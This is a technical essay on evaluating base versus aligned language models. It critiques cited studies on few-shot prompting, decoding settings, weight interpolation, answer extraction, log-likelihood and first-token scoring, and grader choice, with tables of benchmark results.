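The size of the difference is uncertain. Westerhoff and colleagues got a much higher score from Qwen3-32B when they presented the example as an earlier exchange, but they also changed other parts of the test. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared plain text with two prompts that used separate turns, one of which also explained the task at length. The aligned Llama-3.1-8B did best with plain text, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B did best with the long explanation. Neither experiment isolates the effect of layout, which would require using the same examples and instruction in both layouts. The Llama result suggests that the effect would differ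 between models.

With a reasoning model, an earlier reply would normally have some thinking before it. In their Qwen3 prompts, Sorensen and colleagues instead put an empty thinking section in every solved example. This keeps the examples short, but it also shows the model a conversation in which it has always answered without thinking.

### Eight pairs with and without examples

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base and aligned models directly in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They tested eight pairs of models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at every question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K questions solved.

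| Pair | Base, 0 examples | Aligned, 0 examples | Gap | Base, 8 examples | Aligned, 8 examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | −1.7 | 83.3 | 85.8 | +2.6 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | −14.5 | 93.3 | 90.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | +5.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | −29.7 | 93.0 | 96.1 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | −30.7 | 96.2 | 97.4 | +1.2 |
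| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | −32.7 | 95.4 | 91.5 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | −26.7 | 97.1 | 95.8 | −1.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | −31.2 | 97.9 | 95.8 | −2.1 |

Without examples, the five largest aligned models trail their base versions by 27 to 33 points, but with eight examples, no gap is larger than 7.4 points. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that aligned models rely on particular prompting patterns, and that base models can already use their reasoning ability without examples.

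However, the aligned models' zero-shot scores look wrong. Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, solved 67.6% of these grade-school problems in 20 attempts, while the aligned Qwen3-0.6B solved 84.8%. The five largest aligned models all scored between 58% and 70%, despite differing greatly in size and coming from four developers. In Google DeepMind's own test, the aligned Gemma 3 27B scored 95.9% on the same benchmark without examples. A shared obstacle in the test procedure explains the low scores much better than an inability to do arithmetic.

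The prompt's answer format may explain why examples helped every aligned model, and most of the large ones by about 30 points. The prompt for the aligned models required a reply in JSON, a strict data format, with one field for the reasoning and another for a "short and direct" answer. A model might write "21 rolls" in the answer field where the program expects "21", and eight solved examples would show it which form to use. This is a guess, and confirming it would require checking the failed replies.

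The base models faced no such requirement. Munjal and colleagues had a small language model extract the first final answer from each output and ignore everything else, including any further questions the base model had written. A base model therefore didn't have to use the expected form or stop after answering, so it had much less to learn from examples. On GSM8K, examples raised four of the base scores and lowered four. Their small effect on the base models is partly due to this procedure and shouldn't be expected in a test that searches for a fixed closing sentence.

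### Twenty attempts that differ too little

The two kinds of model also generated their 20 attempts in different ways. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used CoT decoding, which starts one attempt from each of the 20 most probable first tokens of a reply, then always chooses the most probable next token.

For the aligned models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature changes each token's probability p to a value proportional to

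p^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.05 raises each token's probability to the 20th power before renormalizing. If the best token has a probability of 0.5 and the next one 0.4, their ratio grows from 1.25 to about 87. Between these two, the model picks the weaker token roughly once in 88 draws, compared with four times in nine at a temperature of 1. A long solution may contain a few near-ties, so the attempts won't all be identical, but most will probably follow the same path.

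This matters a lot when one success is enough. If a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it will solve it at least once in 20 attempts 96% of the time. If all 20 attempts are copies of the first, the chance stays at 15%. An aligned model would also repeat an answer in the wrong form up to 20 times, while a base model that begins its 20 attempts differently has many chances to avoid it.

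The decoding difference applied with and without examples, so it can't by itself explain why eight examples nearly closed the gap. But it does mean that the size of the zero-shot gap doesn't measure the effect of alignment. It also casts doubt on the smaller differences that remain with eight examples. Llama3-70B's gap of 3.9 points is well beyond sampling error, but more varied attempts could easily add that much to the base model's score. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried the same sampling method on the aligned models.

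Their results on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, don't fit the idea that aligned models depend more on examples. One solved example raised the base versions of Llama3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 by 9.9, 16.0 and 13.2 points, while the aligned versions changed by −2.4, +9.0 and +4.7. For Qwen3-14B, however, the aligned model gained more than the base model.

Two apparent errors in the MedCalc tables make the whole set less trustworthy, although they don't affect the four pairs above. The zero-shot rows for the two 3-billion-parameter base models are almost identical across seven categories, which may be a copying error. The one-example row for the smallest Qwen base model also exactly matches the zero-shot row for the 8-billion-parameter one.

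A cleaner experiment would test both models with zero examples and with eight, using the same decoding method and the same way of extracting answers. It would need more than one grader, because Munjal and colleagues also found that the gap on competition mathematics depends on the grader.

### Reasoning models and long examples

Few-shot prompting quickly became unpopular for reasoning models. According to *From Harm to Help* by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), DeepSeek warned in its R1 report that the usual worked examples might lower the model's performance, and tested the model without them. OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models similar advice.

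One possible reason is that the standard examples are too simple. People wrote them for much weaker models, and a reasoning model that imitates them will produce too little reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this with better examples. For each test question, they searched a collection of 114,000 problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They tried three Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on solutions by R1.

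Adding few-shot examples lowered accuracy for all five models on both benchmarks. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5% with one example and by 4 to 8% with three. AIME has so few questions that an individual result could be due to chance, but a consistent decline across five models and two benchmarks is unlikely to be.

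Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, a model treats the test question as the same problem as the example and copies steps that don't apply. For instance, on a divisibility problem with the digits 1 to 8, the model borrowed the idea of two groups that each sum to about 18 from an example about a different property of the same digits. In the second, the example contains a useful method, but the model doesn't recognise it or misapplies it.

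Part of the harm from examples occurs after the model finishes thinking. When the team let a model think with an example in the prompt, then removed the example before the model wrote its answer, accuracy improved but stayed below the level reached without examples. Length may also contribute, because using several R1 solutions as examples adds thousands of tokens before the question. Replacing them with irrelevant text of the same length would help test this.

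The examples did contain information the models could use. Wang and colleagues developed a procedure in which the model compares the example with the test question, writes down which ideas apply to both, and then solves the question without the example. With this procedure, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48%. The procedure takes several rounds of generation, so the result isn't directly comparable with a single direct answer, but it suggests that the ordinary few-shot layout makes poor use of the information.

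*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) appears to contradict these results. On AIME 2024, one example was best or close to best for most of the models trained on R1's solutions, and it improved the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 467% over direct prompting. A score can't exceed 100%, so the starting score must have been below 18%, which is suspiciously low for a strong reasoning model. The direct prompt or the answer format probably lowered the score, and one example fixed the problem. Even here, more examples rarely helped and often hurt, so the two papers' results differ mainly on the effect of the first example.

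Examples can lower the accuracy of other aligned models too. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems under seven sets of rules, most of which depart from the real world. With examples, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules and Gemma 2 27B scored 7%. On a Hong Kong exam benchmark, *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) found that going from zero examples to one sharply lowered accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B-Chat but clearly raised it for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat and Mistral-Small-Instruct.

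Giving both models the same examples doesn't make a test neutral. Olmo 3.1 Think would probably score lower on MATH if a tester gave it the four examples that its base version gets, and some of that drop would be unrelated to what it can do for a user who simply asks a question.

### Turning down the strength of alignment

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked at few-shot scores between the base and aligned versions of a model. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and added back only part of the difference:

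W(λ) = W_B + λ(W_A − W_B)

W_B and W_A are the base and aligned weights. Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the aligned model, and λ = 0.5 puts every weight halfway between the two. No further training is necessary. The team tried nine values of λ for 18 models on 21 datasets, with 1 to 20 solved examples per prompt. They also measured how often a judge preferred each model's replies to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended user requests.

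Here are seven of the 18 models. The last column is the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in points, when the best few-shot mixture replaces the aligned model.

| Model | Base | Aligned | Best mixture | λ of best | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
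| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 0.25 | −6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not measured |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 0.75 | −4.4 |

The full aligned version was not the best for any of the 18 models. For 17 of them, some mixture of the base and aligned versions beat both, usually by a point or two. Without mixing, the base version did better for nine models and the aligned version for the other nine. All four Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did better as base models, while all five from Llama 3.1 onwards did better as aligned ones, so any few-shot loss seems to have shrunk in newer models of that family.

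Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Judging from the dataset sizes, the standard error of each average is roughly 0.4 points, so gaps under about 0.8 may be chance. Choosing the best of nine mixtures on the same questions also inflates the top score slightly. But scores peaked below λ = 1 for every model, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

If alignment only damaged few-shot ability, the base model should perform best, as it did for Mixtral 8x22B, and if alignment only helped, the aligned model should. A peak between the two suggests that the change in weights both helps and harms performance on these tasks, and that the harm grows faster near the aligned model. The peak could also be unrelated to alignment, since averaging the weights of related models often improves performance slightly.

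The harm could still be a format effect. İrsoy and colleagues print prompts in plain text, mostly ending in "Answer:", without a chat template. The aligned scores therefore measure S(A,p), and some of the aligned models might have done better with the examples as chat turns. İrsoy and colleagues suggest both forgetting and excessive chattiness as causes. Chattiness can spoil a generated answer, and the tendency to write answers out may also lower scores on the eight datasets that use only log-likelihood scoring.

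### When the loss is real

A test for a real loss needs examples that contain information the model can't get elsewhere. Suppose we add 3 to the correct answer in each of the two solved problems, so the bus has 15 free seats and Mina has 17 whole eggs. A model that learns from the examples will answer 24 for the baker's rolls, and one that relies on its training will answer 21. Both answers have the same form, so readability can't explain the difference.

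Even then, an aligned model might recognise the pattern but answer 21 because it treats the examples as mistakes. That would be a change in what it tends to do, and an explicit instruction to follow the examples could reverse it. If the model still answered 21 after that instruction, a loss of ability would be more plausible.

In a large study, Sorensen and colleagues made a similar distinction between examples that bring out knowledge a model already has and examples that must override its expectations. Most of their tasks require the second kind. In one, the model gets up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and has to predict the next. They compared the base and aligned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B.

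On these tasks, the aligned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On eight general benchmarks, where examples mainly bring out knowledge the model already has, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. The team gave each aligned model the best of three prompts but used the same prompt for every base model, which favored the aligned models. An unsuitable prompt therefore probably doesn't explain most of their losses.

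Aligned models are often only slightly less accurate than their base versions. On the survey task, the loss was 1.7 points for Gemma, 0.5 for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. The probabilities changed far more. The average negative log-probability of the person's actual answer rose from 1.50 in the base Gemma model to 4.10 in the aligned one, which makes that answer about 13 times less probable on a geometric average. The aligned model was overconfident in its guesses, even though its top choice was correct nearly as often as the base model's.

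These figures average over different numbers of examples, so they don't show directly how fast each model learns. An aligned model could start with worse expectations about a person and then improve just as quickly. The gain from examples is the better measure:

G(M) = S(M, k examples) − S(M, 0 examples)

If the aligned model scores lower without examples but has the same gain from them (G), it has lost something other than the ability to learn from examples. If its G is smaller on a task where examples carry new information and nearly all answers are readable, it has probably lost some of that ability. On ordinary benchmarks, a smaller G may only mean that the aligned model already knew the format.

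Sorensen and colleagues also trained new models from the same base weights on many examples of one task at a time, with several valid answers for each. On multiple-choice tasks from sources kept out of training, these models matched the base versions' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat them in 3 and fell behind in 2. Further training evidently doesn't have to weaken a model's use of examples. The weakening more likely comes from the current mixture of chats and problems with a single right answer, although the new models also benefited from training on prompts laid out much like the test.

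## How answers are scored and extracted

To score a reply, a program or a person has to decide which answer the model gave. Different methods for doing this can produce opposite results for the same reply. The choice of method affects the score gap between base and aligned models because the two tend to have trouble with different methods. An aligned model often starts with a sentence where the method requires a letter, while a base model often gives its answer and keeps writing.

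### One question under three scorers

Here is an invented multiple-choice question:

> A metal spoon and a wooden spoon have been in the same drawer all night. Why does the metal one feel colder?
> A. It is colder
> B. It draws heat from the hand faster
> C. It is heavier
> D. It reflects light
> Answer:

Log-likelihood scoring can compare either the option letters or the full answer texts. With letters, the program looks up each letter's probability as the next token, and with full texts, it adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. The table gives invented figures for one model on a question whose right answer is B, counting each word as one token.

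| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the full text | Tokens | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It is colder | 0.30 | −4.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| B. It draws heat from the hand faster | 0.40 | −9.1 | 7 | −1.3 |
| C. It is heavier | 0.02 | −6.6 | 3 | −2.2 |
| D. It reflects light | 0.03 | −7.5 | 3 | −2.5 |

The model is marked right if the program compares the probabilities of the letters, since B has the highest. It is marked wrong if the program compares the probabilities of the full texts, because "It is colder" is about 100 times more probable than the longer text of B. If the program divides each text's log probability by its number of tokens, B scores highest and the model is marked right again.

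The third method is to let the model write a response and then extract its answer. Suppose an aligned model writes, "Both spoons are at the same temperature, so A is wrong. Metal draws heat from the hand faster. The answer is B." A program that takes the first standalone capital letter will extract A, while one that looks for the letter after "The answer is" will extract B.

### Correcting for the length of an answer

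For an answer made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the uncorrected full-text score is

L = Σ log P(tⱼ | prompt, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Each term is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower totals. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note from the non-profit group behind lm-evaluation-harness, describes three corrections:

- Dividing L by the number of tokens. GPT-3's developers did this for most tasks. The result depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so two models that give every string the same probability can get different scores.
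- Dividing L by the number of bytes, which removes that dependence. lm-evaluation-harness reports this score as "acc_norm", next to the uncorrected "acc".
- Subtracting the log-probability that the answer has without the prompt. This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, and it requires another run of the model. GPT-3's developers used it on three benchmarks, apparently just because it raised the scores.

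The objection to counting tokens matters less for a base model and its aligned version, which normally split text in the same way.

*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing an answer's score by its length often over-corrects and favours long answers. Predictable endings could be one cause. After "the United States of", the word "America" is almost certain, so it hardly lowers the answer's total score but still adds to its length. Oostermeijer proposes a "Bayesian accuracy", which computes each option's probability under an explicit assumption about how long answers usually are. It showed less length bias than the corrected and uncorrected scores, but that alone doesn't prove that it ranks models more accurately.

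Correcting for answer length can also change the gap between the two models' scores, because only the aligned model has learned to answer in full sentences and length probably affects the two scores differently.

### One benchmark with three sets of scores

Early users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the scorer. The staff ran three programs on the same models, all with five solved examples. One compared the letters' probabilities, another checked the letter that the model generated, and the third compared full answers, each including its letter. Here are five of the eight models, with scores in percent:

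| Base model | Most probable letter | Generated letter | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by 8 points when the program compares letters, but loses by 4 points when the program compares full answers. The scoring method is a more plausible cause of changes this large than the slight differences in the three prompts' headings.

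The two weakest models score close to the 25% expected from guessing when they pick a letter, but 8 to 10 points above it with full answers. They can probably identify some correct answers but can't reliably match each letter to its option.

The first two columns are nearly the same because, after five solved examples, a letter is very likely to be the next token. The most probable letter is therefore usually what a base model with examples would write. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an aligned model without examples.

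### When the first token is not the answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option letter with the answer in the written reply for six aligned models. On MMLU, the prompt had no solved examples and asked for a single letter. The two answers still differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 13.2% for Llama 2 70B and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B.

The scores differed much less. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% when graded on its text and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens, a difference of about 6 points. A mismatch changes the score only when exactly one of the two answers is right, and these changes partly cancel out. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two scoring methods extract the same answers.

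Some mismatches were refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its text answers scored zero, while scoring by letter probability still produced an option for each question. An example in the prompt could also distort the first token. On opinion questions, Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that showed the answer format with the line "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was then C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were more evenly spread.

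*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers to changes in the prompt. The two were about equally robust only for Mistral, the one model whose first-token answers matched its written answers.

These are old models, but the mismatch persisted in newer ones. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked how often an aligned model's most probable first token was an option letter at all. They also tried starting the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". These are their results on MMLU, in percent:

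| Aligned model | Top token is an option letter | Same, with prefilling | Score from comparing letters | Same, with prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |

Without prefilling, Llama-3.1-8B would have started its answer with something other than a letter on nine out of ten questions. Its letter score was still only 5 points lower than with prefilling, so the letters' probabilities, though small, still held most of the information. But this doesn't always hold. Gemma-2-9B's letter score was 33.9% without prefilling and 72.1% with it, so a tester who compared only the letters, without prefilling, would have concluded that a fairly capable model knew very little.

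The Llama figures aren't fully consistent. If the top token is a letter on 99.3% of questions, restricting the choice to letters can only change the answer on the other 0.7%. Yet Cappelletti and colleagues report that the restriction raises accuracy from 64.0% to 68.4%. The two measurements may have treated spaces before the letters differently.

Even when the top token is a letter, it may not be an answer, as in a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". Asking for only an option was less reliable than prefilling. That instruction raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score to 70.2% but lowered Ministral-8B's from 62.1% to 57.0%.

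Alignment seems to make the first token less informative. On GSM8K, the aligned Gemma 4 31B assigns a probability of 0.995 to a single opening token, while its base version spreads the probability more widely (*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026)). Forcing the aligned model to start with a less probable token hardly changed its accuracy, so its usual opening is mostly stylistic. If it opened its replies to multiple-choice questions the same way, a letter scorer would be comparing answer letters whose combined probability was at most 0.005.

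### How to check a letter score

A scorer that compares a fixed set of options always returns a number, even when the model is about to do a different task. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The prompt quotes a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would answer correctly. The model has to choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90.

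On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, so the model was about to answer the quoted question. The five numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The scorer still rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and reported the result as a forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, with an AUC of 0.49 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. But the forecasts' squared error was still slightly worse than that of always forecasting 50%.

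The check that Guo and colleagues propose is easy to run. Add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, counting each distinct token once:

M = Σ P(first token of option | prompt)

In the spoon example, M is 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.75. If the median M over a benchmark is below 0.5, the model assigns more than half of its probability to something other than the answer options on at least half the questions.

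A score can still be useful when M is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues measured the models' confidence in their own trivia answers by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". The median combined probability of the two words was below one in ten million, but their relative probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUC 0.86). Llama-3.1-8B's letters on MMLU are a similar case. A low M is a reason to check what the model writes when it can write freely.

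A high M isn't enough for first-token scoring, because the options also need different first tokens. In one setup, adding a space before each option raised M from almost zero to 0.99 for Qwen3-4B. But all five options then began with the same space token, so a first-token scorer gave them identical scores.

All these models were aligned, but the same check works on a base model. Reporting M for both base and aligned models would show whether a letter score suits them equally well.

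### Run-on text and stop strings

Base models are more likely to cause extraction errors by continuing to write after the answer. Given two solved problems and the question about the baker's rolls, a base model may write "The final answer is 21." and then add "Problem: A farmer has 50 sheep and sells 8. How many are left? Solution: 50 − 8 = 42. The final answer is 42." Both solutions are correct, but a program that takes the last number will extract 42 and mark the baker's question wrong.

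Nothing in the prompt marks the third exercise as the last, so the base model may well keep writing after it. If the testing program uses a stop string such as "Problem:", it ends the text as soon as the model writes that string, but the text continues if the model labels its next question "Exercise 2" instead. A stop string that appears in a normal solution can also cut the answer short.

The tester can instead take the first answer in the output. This works when the model goes on to generate questions of its own, but it fails when the first answer is wrong and the model corrects it later.

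### BOSE, a scoring method for base models

*BOSE*, proposed by Luan and colleagues, uses a different method for each of two kinds of task. For open questions, the prompt contains solved examples labelled "Problem:" and "Solution:" and no other instructions. Each solution begins with "Let's think step by step" and ends with the final answer in a box. Generation stops at the string "Problem:".

For multiple-choice questions, BOSE removes the list of options and puts each answer into the text as if filling in a blank. To test whether a model knows China's capital, it compares "The capital of China is Beijing" with "The capital of China is Shanghai". The winner is the text with the lowest perplexity:

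perplexity = exp(−L / n)

This is the same as choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, so BOSE may also favour long answers. The method doesn't suit questions that depend on seeing the options, such as "Which of these statements is false?"

Luan and colleagues judged BOSE by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same n items:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

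C is the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, and D is the number they rank in opposite ways. A τ of 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed orderings.

They first tested stability by correlating the scores of pretraining checkpoints with the amount of training, using models with about 1 and 2 billion parameters. "Usual" means an instruction without examples for the first six benchmarks and a comparison of option letters for the last three.

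| Benchmark | 1B, usual | 1B, BOSE | 2B, usual | 2B, BOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMath | 0.418 | 0.669 | 0.524 | 0.736 |
| MGSM, Chinese | 0.375 | 0.234 | 0.376 | 0.617 |
| Gaokao2023EN | 0.537 | 0.629 | 0.543 | 0.597 |
| CollegeMath | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.721 |
| Minerva Math | 0.264 | 0.089 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| Multi_LogiEval | 0.099 | 0.146 | 0.324 | 0.362 |
| MMLU | 0.637 | 0.845 | 0.795 | 0.834 |
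| CMMLU | 0.754 | 0.895 | 0.941 | 0.893 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.382 | 0.778 | 0.603 | 0.874 |

BOSE did better in 14 of the 18 comparisons. It did worse on Minerva Math at both sizes, on the Chinese part of MGSM for the smaller model, and on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, for the larger one. The average τ rose from 0.423 to 0.552 for the smaller model and from 0.566 to 0.648 for the larger one. Most of the smaller model's gain came from multiple choice, where τ rose by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.07 on open questions. That fits the MMLU results, where weak models did better with full answers than with letters.

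A high τ here only means that scores rise steadily during training, so a scorer that mainly measured how fluently a model writes could also get a high τ.

The second test bears more directly on the score gap. Luan and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring base models also produced the highest-scoring aligned models. They gave the aligned models ordinary instructions and tested the base models both ways. This test covered only open questions, so it provides no evidence about the filled blanks.

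| Benchmark | Six Llama pairs, usual | Six Llama pairs, BOSE | 16 own checkpoints, usual | 16 own checkpoints, BOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMath | 0.467 | 0.867 | −0.070 | 0.367 |
| MGSM, Chinese | 0.467 | 0.867 | 0.050 | −0.150 |
| Gaokao2023EN | 0.467 | 0.867 | 0.020 | 0.128 |
| CollegeMath | 0.467 | 0.733 | 0.142 | 0.483 |
| Minerva Math | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.314 | 0.507 |
| Multi_LogiEval | 0.602 | 0.733 | −0.017 | 0.230 |

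The Llama results are easy to achieve, though they look excellent. Six models make only 15 pairs, and the rise in τ from 0.467 to 0.867 means that three more pairs agree. The models have 1, 3, 8, 8, 70 and 70 billion parameters. If both sets of scores rose with size, the 13 pairs of different sizes would agree, and τ would be 0.733 even if the two same-size pairs disagreed. BOSE mostly restored the expected result that bigger models do better, which the usual prompt had obscured.

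The 16 checkpoints are a harder test and closer to the decisions developers face. BOSE raised the average τ from 0.073 to 0.261, although τ fell on MGSM. With 16 independent items, τ has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. Three of the six BOSE values reach that threshold, one of them barely, and none of the values from the usual scoring do. BOSE therefore helps somewhat in choosing a checkpoint to align, but many of its rankings would still be wrong.

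Luan and colleagues also compared four prompts on open-weight base models and averaged the scores over the six open benchmarks. "Labels" means "Problem:" and "Solution:" without an instruction, so the last column is BOSE.

| Base model | Instruction, no examples | Instruction, examples | Labels, no examples | Labels, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
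| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

BOSE gave the best score in 28 of the 36 pairs of model and benchmark. Seven of the eight exceptions involve the Qwen models, which already did well with a bare instruction. On Minerva Math, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.5% with BOSE and 37.9% with an instruction and examples. This is another sign that Qwen's base models have seen a lot of question-and-answer text.

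Adding examples to the instruction lowered both Qwen averages. On the Chinese MGSM problems, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 68.4% to 6.4%, although it scored 81.6% with BOSE's examples. Run-on text is a likely cause, because the instruction prompt has no label between its examples and the program therefore has no fixed word to stop at. Luan and colleagues didn't test the stop string separately, so this is an inference.

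To test whether BOSE improved answers or only made them easier for their program to read, the team also had GPT-4o judge the replies of one base model, apparently Llama-3.1-8B. On CMath, a set of Chinese primary-school problems, the program accepted 20.6% of replies to the bare instruction and 53.5% with BOSE. GPT-4o accepted 22.7% and 53.9%. Nearly all of the 33-point gain remained under a lenient judge, so the prompt had mainly changed the answers themselves.

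Extraction mattered more on CollegeMath. With the bare instruction, the team's program accepted 2.9% of replies as correct while GPT-4o accepted 9.9%, so the program apparently missed most of the correct answers.

### Two graders on the same mathematics benchmark

After extraction, a grader checks whether the answer matches the official one. Munjal and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. They graded their Math-500 results with both Math-Verify, a Hugging Face program for comparing mathematical expressions, and a standard grader based on text patterns.

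| Pair | Aligned, standard | Aligned, Math-Verify | Base, standard | Base, Math-Verify | Gap, standard | Gap, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0 | 79.0 | 75.0 | 73.8 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.2 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 70.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama-3B | 67.2 | 64.2 | 29.0 | 33.6 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 83.0 | 85.8 | 83.0 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.2 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
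| Llama3-70B | 59.8 | 56.8 | 52.6 | 53.2 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.2 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 86.0 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 94.2 | 88.6 | 93.8 | 89.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Qwen3-14B loses 10.8 points from alignment under the standard grader, but almost none under Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify raises the aligned model's score by 6.4 points and lowers the base model's by 3.6. The switch also eliminates Qwen3-8B's loss of 12.4 points.

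Kimi-K2's gap changes sign, but 0.4 points is only two questions out of 500. At scores around 85 to 90%, a difference on this benchmark must be about 3 points to be significant, so neither grader shows a detectable gap for Kimi-K2.

Neither grader is consistently more lenient. Munjal and colleagues checked some cases by hand and found that Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had written the fraction with a different command in LaTeX, the typesetting language used for the benchmark's answers. The standard grader accepted the answer. Both graders rejected "C" where the official answer was "(C)" in LaTeX formatting.

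As on GSM8K, a small model (Qwen3-0.6B) extracted the base models' answers, while the aligned models had to put theirs in a JSON field. LaTeX commands begin with a backslash, which has a special meaning in JSON, so an aligned model that wrote a fraction in ordinary LaTeX could have had its answer corrupted before grading. It is unknown whether this happened, but such an error would affect only the aligned models.

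The grader matters even more on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of altered problems meant to catch memorised solutions. The aligned Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% with the standard grader and 68.1% with Math-Verify. Its drop from Math-500 is 38 points with the standard grader but 16 with Math-Verify, so much of what looks like memorisation may be a grading problem.

### Judge models and their errors

A language model can extract or grade answers that no fixed rule covers, but it also makes errors. Wang and colleagues measured these errors on hand-labelled replies to opinion questions, where the model had to identify the chosen option or recognise a refusal.

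| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Matching strings | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

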